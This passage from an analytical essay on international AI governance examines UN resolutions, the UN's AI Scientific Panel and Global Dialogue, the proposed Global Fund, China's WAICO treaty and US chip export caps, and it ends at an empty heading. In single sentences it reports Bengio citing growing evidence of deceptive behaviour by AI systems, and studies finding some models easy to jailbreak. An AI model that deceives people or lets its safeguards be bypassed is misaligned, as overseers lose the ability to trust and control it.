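Each of the 193 states in the United Nations General Assembly has one vote, regardless of its wealth or its AI industry, so the Assembly is the obvious place to look for an equal voice in making the rules. In 2024 it passed two resolutions on AI and agreed on a Global Digital Compact. It has since created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants to add a $3 billion fund. The Assembly can set up bodies inside the UN, but its resolutions are recommendations that do not bind states. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, supported the early steps but now opposes both the panel and the Dialogue.

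### From two resolutions to a compact

The UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on AI without a vote on 21 March 2024. The draft from ten days earlier, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 state sponsors. More than 120 states backed the resolution by the end, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Much of the text concerns access, though the title is about safety. States resolved to close the AI divide between and within countries, and called for funding, technical assistance and help with compute for developing countries. They also called on each other to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, a fairly firm demand for a text of this kind.

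China led the next resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. States agreed that all of them should have "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". The text names no country, but that phrase seems aimed at the United States. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role, then strongly criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

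Each government could support the other's text partly because neither required much of them. Both texts cover only non-military AI, and both refer to transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology may refuse to transfer it. The Chinese text therefore supports a right to develop AI without obstruction, but not a right to be supplied with chips or models.

States adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In its AI chapter, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, they decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue. They asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to pay for capacity building, and promised to review the whole Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

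### What resolution 79/325 created

Negotiators needed another eleven months to agree how the two bodies would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the result, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. American diplomats let the AI resolution through, although they demanded a vote that day on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of post-Soviet countries. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that they cast the only vote against.

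| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity, for three years | governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| How often | one report a year, with up to two updates to the Assembly | up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Result | a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research | a summary by two Co-Chairs |
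| Money | existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | the same |

The Assembly gave neither body any power over states or companies. The Panel can report that a safeguard fails, but it cannot recommend that governments require a better one. The Dialogue covers seven topics, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights and open-source models, but has no mandate to negotiate a treaty, inspect a laboratory or penalise anyone. The closest step to a decision comes in 2027, when the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. These consultations will inform the review of the Compact, where states may also decide whether to continue the two bodies.

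The budget also affects whether states have an equal voice. The Assembly provided no new money, so it could only encourage states, companies and foundations to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel. A small state's delegation may therefore depend on a donor for its air fare, even though the state has the same right to attend as Germany.

Negotiators strengthened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. One revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The next draft excluded military AI from the scope of the resolution itself. The final version also limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. Officials restated the exclusion before the Geneva meeting, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares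 first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

The UN handles military AI through separate channels. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists separate Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and on AI in international security, along with a group of government experts discussing a binding instrument on such weapons. The Security Council has also held briefings on AI.

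The boundary between civilian and military uses of AI is hard to draw, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in a rival's power grid. Delegates at the Dialogue may discuss the risk to the hospital, but what armed forces will do with the same model is outside the mandate. A state that mainly fears its rivals therefore gets little security from this forum, which deals with risks from accidents, criminals and the technology itself.

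### How the Panel was chosen

The Secretary-General had to hold an open call with published criteria and propose 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees could not serve, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly also asked for geographical and gender balance and for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. It set no regional quotas, so it is unclear exactly when a list would fall short of geographical balance.

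Guterres proposed his list of members on 4 February 2026. The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. No country may have more than two members, so three countries must have two each. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, names Germany and the United States as two of the three. The first report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ethiopia and Uganda, as well as an Iranian and an Israeli. The Co-Chairs are Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The rules require one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

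The Panel's membership is broad by the standards of the field. But nationality is only a rough guide to whose concerns an expert will raise, since members take no instructions from governments and a scientist from a poor country may have spent a whole career in a rich one. Guterres made a more modest case for the Panel, saying its findings would let all states engage "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity, as Newsday reported. A government without its own AI experts can at least read the same assessment as everyone else.

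### The vote on its members

The Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, so about 61 per cent of the membership voted in favour.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Competitiveness was also an open reason for the American vote, as she did not want the UN to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic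 competition.

The objection is weak as a description of the Panel, because a body that may only summarise research cannot regulate anything. It makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel's work might lead to. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had no power to regulate either, but its first report in 1990 helped prepare the climate convention of 1992. It is also a little odd to tell the UN to return to peace and security when the Assembly had just excluded military AI from both bodies.

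Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member. Its representative said that Russia's nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Candidates must disclose such interests, but the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without withholding support from the other 39.

China asked the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

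### The first report

Guterres and the Co-Chairs launched the Preliminary Report, which covers seven domains, in New York on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). According to Mila, one of its central findings is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to UN News (2026), Bengio told reporters that scientists cannot yet rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI, whether the AI acts alone or people misuse it, and cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

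Governments named these dangers at Bletchley and Seoul but left them out of the New Delhi declaration less than five months earlier. The dangers are now back on the agenda through the UN process, which many governments value mainly for development. The Panel also covered benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer and faster vaccine development, and harms to people rather than states. Hickok and colleagues mention the Panel's evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

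The Panel's members had less than five months between their appointment and the launch, which is probably why the report is called "preliminary". Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation. The UN report's main advantage is political, because governments that had no part in the Bletchley process appointed the people who wrote it and will find it harder to dismiss as the work of a few rich countries. The Assembly lets the Panel add thematic briefs to its annual report when the Panel thinks them necessary.

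### Two days in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In a summary published on 8 September, they reported more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200 to more than 4,200 participants, perhaps because some include everyone who registered and others only those who came. All 193 UN member states could take part, but by the Co-Chairs' count about 30 sent no delegation. Brookings nevertheless described the meeting as the first international AI forum where all 193 sat at the same table.

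Countries' part in the preparations is a better measure of their voice in the Dialogue than attendance, which is a crude one. The Co-Chairs spent months asking governments and others what the Dialogue should discuss and how. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), an assessment by two researchers at the Indian organisation Digital Futures Lab, reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Countries could influence the agenda before the meeting, but it remains unclear how far the Co-Chairs will act on what they heard.

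The Co-Chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, compute, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and access to technology are essential.
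- Everyone involved must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and the protection of children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to cooperate.

None of the four specifies who would pay, how much or when. Two ambassadors wrote the summary, and the other governments did not have to sign it. The Dialogue did not set a threshold for dangerous models, prohibit any use of AI, raise money or create an inspection system. The Assembly had not given it the power to do most of these things. The next Co-Chairs will have the harder task at the session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

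Even on human rights, governments may agree less than they appear to. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars, compares delegations' statements and concludes that a rights-based approach divides governments. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights.

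But not mentioning rights in a short speech is weak evidence of opposing them. Japan sponsored the American-led resolution of 2024, which has a paragraph on human rights, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. It seems more likely that some governments disagree about how much weight rights should have, and that a bloc of over 130 countries leaves out whatever some members cannot support. Those differences are still a problem for anyone hoping to draft common understandings by May.

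### Critics and defenders

Much of the criticism from civil society is about who could speak. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions, praises the Co-Chairs but finds that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role and that governments had few direct exchanges with anyone else. It also asks for help with visas, especially for people from the Global South. Activists who are refused visas cannot attend meetings in Geneva or New York, and states could fix this without reaching any agreement on AI.

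The coalitions also want bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological or nuclear threats. These would give the Dialogue something close to an obligation. The list also includes AI that enables lethal force, but the Dialogue could take this up only in part because it excludes military uses.

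Aneja and Gupta make a more fundamental criticism. They think the UN treats limited access to AI as a deficit to overcome, without asking who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads or whether it helps development at all. They also find that participants discussed harms without identifying the companies and governments responsible, and that they largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. The Assembly is to blame for the omission of warfare, but police surveillance is a civil matter that delegates were free to raise. Aneja and Gupta also regret the absence of the United States.

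The legal scholars conclude nearly the opposite, that access is the one recurring theme that fits the UN's mandate and could produce commitments. Both views may be right. States can agree on access because it lets them postpone deciding who is responsible for harm, and a commitment on access would still help a country without compute more than another year of discussion.

Defenders reply that the UN combines universality with political legitimacy in a way other forums do not. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) makes this case on the grounds that all countries take part on formally equal terms. The article concedes that universality also makes it hard to agree on more than the least ambitious countries will accept. Hickok and colleagues are more optimistic and see growing convergence around an approach based on human rights,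 though the statements in Geneva only partly support this view.

The climate precedent partly supports the defenders' case, because it suggests that a weak scientific body can lead to a treaty. But the United States took part in the climate negotiations and ratified the 1992 convention. A universal forum can give every state a voice and still leave them all without influence over the country that produces the most capable models. If the absent state also has the most to lose from restraint, the others may reach consensus more easily, but their agreement may be less useful.

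### The proposed Global Fund

The proposed Global Fund for AI is the part of the UN's work that comes closest to benefit sharing, whereas the Dialogue gives countries a seat but no money for computers. The Secretary-General set out the plan for the fund in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where connectivity is unreliable and expertise minimal, to tier 4, where companies develop the largest models. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

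The Fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. At tier 1, a country typically has a national strategy, basic computers in a university or government institution, and a few trials in areas such as health or farming. If the money were split equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million. That could pay for a modest computing centre and some training, but not a frontier model.

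The Fund would close once it had met its goals, which makes it much closer to Rawls's limited duty of assistance than to the permanent share of AI profits that Beitz's argument favours. Its steering committee would include donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including representatives of the recipients. Recipients would therefore have some say, but far less than their equal vote gives them in the Assembly.

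All the proposed sources of money are voluntary:

- Governments and foundations would provide the core, and development banks could add loans.
- Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take transactions worth $6 trillion at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower.
- Exchanges for digital assets could make similar donations.
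- Bonds could bring in money early, as they did for vaccines, but the vaccine bonds rested on legally binding pledges from donor states for 10 to 20 years.
- Creditor countries could cancel debts if the debtor spent an equivalent sum on AI.

The Secretary-General's report cites a charge on airline tickets as a successful precedent. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the Fund would need more than twenty years to collect $3 billion.

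Guterres adopted the top of the range, $3 billion, as his target in New Delhi in February 2026. He told the summit that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026), which is true only of the very few companies with revenue above $300 billion a year. Investment is a better comparison, and the Fund's target is 1.5 per cent of the $200 billion investment boost for India that Nolan reported from the same summit. That figure covers only one country and may include public money, but it gives an idea of how small the request is.

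No government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to the Fund. In July 2026 Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for it soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He had more success with a network of capacity-building centres, where nominating an existing centre costs a government much less than contributing to the Fund. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated institutions.

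No government seems to have opposed the Fund by name. The United States is unlikely to contribute, given its vote against the Panel and Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance. Other donors also have a competitive reason to hold back. A state that finances AI abroad through its own programme can favour its own suppliers and take the credit, as the United States does when it offers finance to countries that import American AI. In a pooled fund, by contrast, a committee would decide where the money went. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will probably have to find the first donor.

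## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's first Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, 29 states signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed the organisation and will host it. China's leaders present it as a response to poorer countries that want their own AI and a say in the rules. Fairness here mostly means development and the equality of sovereign states. China is also one of the two leading AI powers. Its core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

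### From an initiative to a treaty

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative, which China (2025) later filed with a UN commission on science and technology, calls on states to give equal weight to development and security, and to pursue security that is "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable". It also calls for equal rights to develop and use AI regardless of a country's size or political system, a greater voice for developing countries, testing based on risk levels, and human control over AI. It opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. It names no country, but the United States had begun to restrict sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier.

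Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. At the same conference, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is more practical than the initiative. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), a sympathetic account by two Russian academics, highlights the plan's sections on shared infrastructure, open-source software, cooperation on data, and AI for health care, education and farming. A government could support work in all these areas without being obliged to provide anyone with a specific amount of anything.

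Chinese officials describe WAICO with a phrase they translate as "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", which CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, repeated a month before the signing. The Chinese phrase consists of three verbs meaning discuss together, build together and share together. It became familiar through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Discussing together is a form of equal voice, and sharing together is a form of benefit sharing. Building together distinguishes the idea from aid, because the partner also has to contribute something, such as land, data, money or a market. In many Belt and Road projects, the partner contributed borrowed money and Chinese companies did the construction. The phrase can therefore describe a gift, a joint venture or an ordinary sale.

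### What the agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the agreement article by article. The agreement's four purposes are to develop AI that is human-centric and available to all, create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI, narrow the AI divide, and address risks collectively while promoting safe and trustworthy AI.

| Subject | Provision |
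| --- | --- |
| Scope | civilian AI only |
| Membership | open to any state, with the Council's approval |
| Organs | a Council, which decides, and a Secretariat |
| Voting | consensus; failing that, two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Quorum | two-thirds of all members |
| Money | annual contributions, outside donations that the Council approves, and revenue from cooperative projects |
| Entry into force | three ratifications |
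| Withdrawal | at least one year's notice |

On paper, this gives members a fairly equal voice. Magliveras mentions no veto or weighted votes, so China could be outvoted. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 of those could carry a decision over the other eight. In practice, China will have far more influence than its one vote gives it, because it is the host, probably the largest donor, and the source of much of what other members hope to receive. For example, a government that hopes China will build it a training centre is unlikely to organise a majority against China.

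Contributions will follow the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, although the Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling. One possible reason for it is that the postal union's classes vary less than contributions on the UN's scale. China pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, while most WAICO members pay well under one per cent each. On that scale, China would owe roughly three quarters of WAICO's contributions, which would make WAICO look like a Chinese agency.

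In Magliveras's account, the only clear duty on members is to pay their contributions, and a state that leaves must still pay what it owes. Members have common purposes on safety and sharing but no specific obligations. They don't have to test models, report accidents or supply chips, and there are no inspectors or penalties. Members with more advanced AI may pay a higher contribution, but they have no heavier duty of care.

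Magliveras suggests that WAICO could later adopt binding rules without a further treaty. That seems doubtful, because an international organisation has only the powers that its members give it, and the functions he lists are ones such as aligning strategies and standards, building consensus and sharing good practice. The aim of a "non-discriminatory environment", which echoes the UN resolution that China led in 2024, is also limited. US export controls are the obvious target, but the United States has not joined and has no obligations to WAICO's members under the treaty.

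Several things that would settle how fair the organisation is are not yet public, including the budget, the amount each member will pay and the first projects. WAICO was still choosing its leadership when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* appeared. (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.)

### Ratification

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reported that Russia's government had also accepted it, in a decree published on 18 November, and told its foreign ministry to notify China. If no other state has ratified the agreement, it needs one more state to enter into force.

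The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but it could also undermine the equal voice that the voting rules promise. If the third state were Belarus, the Council would have three members and a quorum of two, so China and Russia could adopt rules by themselves if consensus failed. A single vote could decide, as Magliveras fears, only if the other member present abstained, since two-thirds of two votes means both. (For a Council of 29 he gives 13 as the smallest winning vote, but the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of that is 14.) His underlying worry is still sound, because the Council's early decisions will include its rules of procedure and financial regulations. Brazil or Kenya could join a year later and find both already in place. China could avoid this by waiting for more members before the Council adopts anything important.

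In November China's government said WAICO was still preparing for full operation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Anything other countries have received so far has therefore come from the Chinese government or Chinese companies, not from WAICO.

### Gifts and sales

At the conference in July, Xi promised training for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather-warning system. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, puts the training offer at 5,000 places. Chinese companies already release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run.

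| What | Provider | Cost to the recipient | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 training places | Chinese government | probably free | promised |
| Weather-warning system | Chinese government | unclear | promised |
| Cooperation centres | Chinese government and partners | unclear | promised |
| Open-weight models | Chinese companies | free to download, but not to run | in use |
| Access to models that Chinese companies host | Chinese companies | a price per use | on sale |
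| Platform to match supply and demand | WAICO | depends on the deal | planned |

The training is the clearest gift and the only item with a number. Divided equally, the 5,000 places would come to about 135 for each of the 37 members other than China, or fewer than 40 for each developing country in the Group of 77. That could make a real difference to a ministry in Lesotho or Togo with a handful of specialists, but very little to Indonesia. The benefit also depends on what the courses teach. Learning to test any supplier's model would help a country govern AI, whereas learning to operate one Chinese company's product would mainly help it use that product.

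Open-weight models are worth more, though a free model still needs computers, electricity and engineers. A health ministry in Zambia could download one, adapt it to Bemba and run it on a local server, and no foreign company could cut off its access. If the ministry has no suitable server, it will probably pay to rent one or to use a hosted version. Companies decide which models to release, and the WAICO agreement does not oblige them to release the next one.

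The matching platform, which is mainly a commercial idea, could be the largest part of WAICO's work. A member would describe what it needs, such as a system to detect crop disease, and the platform would find a supplier. WAICO may keep revenue from cooperative projects. It may also accept corporate donations if the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's aims. A Chinese cloud company might in theory donate to WAICO and then win contracts through its platform. Publishing tenders and a list of donors would make this easier to detect.

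The launch showed the same mixture. The treaty was signed on the eve of an industry fair, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported the two as outcomes of one event.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The 29 original signatories were China, 12 other Asian states (counting Russia), ten African states, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced before that day that it would join. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. By November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

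The first 37 countries have roughly 40 per cent of the world's population, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that share. SESEC cites a higher estimate of nearly half the world's population.

Members have different reasons to join, most of which have to be inferred from their circumstances. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba are under extensive Western sanctions, so Chinese technology is often the only advanced technology they can get. Kazakhstan has made AI a national priority and sent its minister for AI to sign. Xinhua reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the conference WAICO could become a leading institution. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa can buy from both China and the West, and membership improves their bargaining position with each.

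American policy has probably helped China here. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies points to rapid changes in Washington, including short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. A government that plans to run its tax office on a foreign model for ten years will care whether it could lose access within months. Chinese open weights are reasonable insurance against that, even for a government that prefers the American product.

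Joining also requires little of members. They give up no other partnerships, accept no safety inspections and can leave after a year. Russia and Iran also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. A signature therefore shows that a government saw some possible benefit, not that it prefers China's approach to AI.

SESEC's list includes no G7 country and no EU member state. Magliveras attributes the EU's absence to its having its own binding rules. This cannot be the whole reason, because EU states belong to many organisations whose subjects EU law also covers. Chinese leadership and Russia's founding membership may matter more to them, or they may see little to gain from help they do not need. The United States' rejection of global AI governance, which Kratsios announced in New Delhi, would be enough to explain its absence, and WAICO also competes with the American programme to export AI.

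India's absence is more telling because neither wealth nor membership of a Western alliance explains it. India had hosted a summit on access for developing countries five months earlier and has its own claim to speak for them. It is also a rival of China, and the two countries have a disputed border. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also missing from the list. All three countries belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, so the suggestion that WAICO is a BRICS offshoot is only partly accurate.

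### Security among sovereign states

China's initiative describes common security in language that resembles Olof Palme's, but it lacks the restraint that Palme asked of rivals. WAICO does not cover military AI or require China to limit anything. It also does not cover the most dangerous rivalry in AI, between China and the United States, because the United States is not a member and the two governments have a separate channel for AI incidents.

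China has raised military dangers at the UN Security Council instead. When the Council first met on AI, in July 2023, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for peaceful use and human control. He also accused unnamed developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to preserve their technological dominance. China thus presents the denial of technology as a security threat in itself, whereas alliance security relies on such denial.

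Sovereignty is central to China's position, and it protects governments more than people. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, argued to CEIAS that China's idea of cyber sovereignty means deference to state control of information, unconstrained by international human rights law. Sovereignty also has legitimate uses, since a small state can invoke it to refuse a foreign company's terms. The agreement uses "human-centric" language but does not appear to give individuals any rights, so it adds little to human security.

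Open-weight models are the most useful thing that China's companies share, but they present a harder problem because once a model is public, nobody can recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards. This would matter a great deal for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, though it matters little for one that translates farming advice. The gap between open models and the frontier is now small enough to make this a practical concern. Blablová mentions studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could improve safety if it encouraged more rigorous testing. This would be a good use of the organisation, and members could start with a shared set of tests in their own languages.

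### Provision or influence?

Defenders of WAICO see it as serving countries that others have left out. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's comparison of two paths, one open and inclusive under China, the other a bloc that the United States maintains through export controls. Khodachek and Leksyutina draw a similar contrast. The comparison is too favourable to China, because American companies and agencies also support AI projects in poor countries and Chinese companies keep some models closed. Guterres, who is more independent, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, although Caixin Global (2026) notes that the organisation is outside the UN system.

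Critics see WAICO as a way for China to build markets and political support. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the research institute Bruegel, told CEIAS that China wants open-weight systems to become the global default, which would erode the market share and pricing power of American companies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising standards among WAICO's functions. This could also give China influence, because if 38 countries adopt a data format that Chinese products already use, every other supplier has to pay to adapt. The 38 members also hold about a fifth of the votes in the UN General Assembly, which would help China if it could persuade them to vote together.

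Both accounts can be true of the same project. A free model that reads X-rays in Maputo helps patients whatever the supplier hopes to gain, just as American export finance can help a country that needs computers. A better test than the supplier's motives is whether the recipient can later change supplier. This is fairly easy with downloaded weights, since a ministry can replace one model with another and keep its own data. It would be much harder with a package of Chinese chips, cloud services, software and training.

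On the evidence so far, Blablová seems to describe WAICO most accurately, as mostly a container for work that China already does with individual countries. The grander claims on both sides are premature because the organisation has not yet supplied anything to the countries it is meant to help or set a standard that would tie them to China.

García Herrero also identifies a commercial weakness in the plan. Developers struggle to charge for models that anyone can run for free, and competition has already reduced Chinese AI companies' profits. If these companies respond by keeping their best models closed, WAICO's members will lose the most valuable thing they now receive, unless the Chinese government pays for a replacement.

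## United States export policy and the channel with China

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and US law lets the government decide which foreign buyers may have them. No summit or UN body has comparable power over how much compute a country gets. Successive administrations have used this power for alliance security, letting companies sell fairly freely to close partners, attaching conditions to sales to most other countries, and withholding the best chips from China.

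The current administration also rejects global governance of AI, yet in September 2026 it agreed with China to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Export controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of a rival. The channel makes sense only if an accident in one country could endanger the other, so its premise is closer to Olof Palme's idea of common security.

### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

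The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies never had to comply with its main requirements, but it remains the most explicit attempt to ration compute worldwide. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, companies would have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any country, or to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS would have treated applications differently depending on the destination. Zipp (2025), in *The Final Countdown*, counts 18 trusted countries and around 150 that faced a cap.

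| Countries | Examples | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 close partners | Japan, Germany, Taiwan | no national cap |
| about 150 others | Poland, India, Colombia | presumption of approval up to a national cap, denial above it |
| countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Haiti | presumption of denial |

The groups followed existing alliances only loosely. Poland and Portugal belong to NATO, yet BIS put them under the cap with 15 other EU members. A hospital in Haiti seeking a few chips would have faced the same presumption as a Russian arms company.

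BIS measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

Each capped country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. That equals 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as much. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also had an exception for small orders, which let a single recipient import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and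 without counting against the national allocation.

For Colombia, a middle-income country of about 53 million people, the cap of 50,000 H100s would have been high. At around $30,000 each, that many chips would have cost $1.5 billion before buildings and electricity. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was close to the frontier in 2024. Since 50,000 chips provide 1.2 million chip-hours a day, Colombia could in principle have repeated that training run in 26 days. A shortage of money and engineers would probably have limited Colombia long before the cap did.

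Countries with bigger plans had stronger grounds to object to the default allocation. It did not vary with population, so India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same amount as Uruguay, with 3.4 million. It also fixed the amount of compute for three years while frontier developers kept buying more. The American company xAI already had 100,000 H100s at a single site in Tennessee by the end of 2024.

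Companies could get around the cap by applying for approved status, so in practice access to compute depended more on willingness to accept American supervision than on country. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an approved company from a capped country could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the national default. An approved company from a close partner could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI capacity in a capped country. An American cloud company with a million chips could have put 70,000 of them in Colombia. A ministry in Bogotá could then have rented compute there, but the American company would have owned it and Washington could have revoked the approval.

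### From caps to conditions

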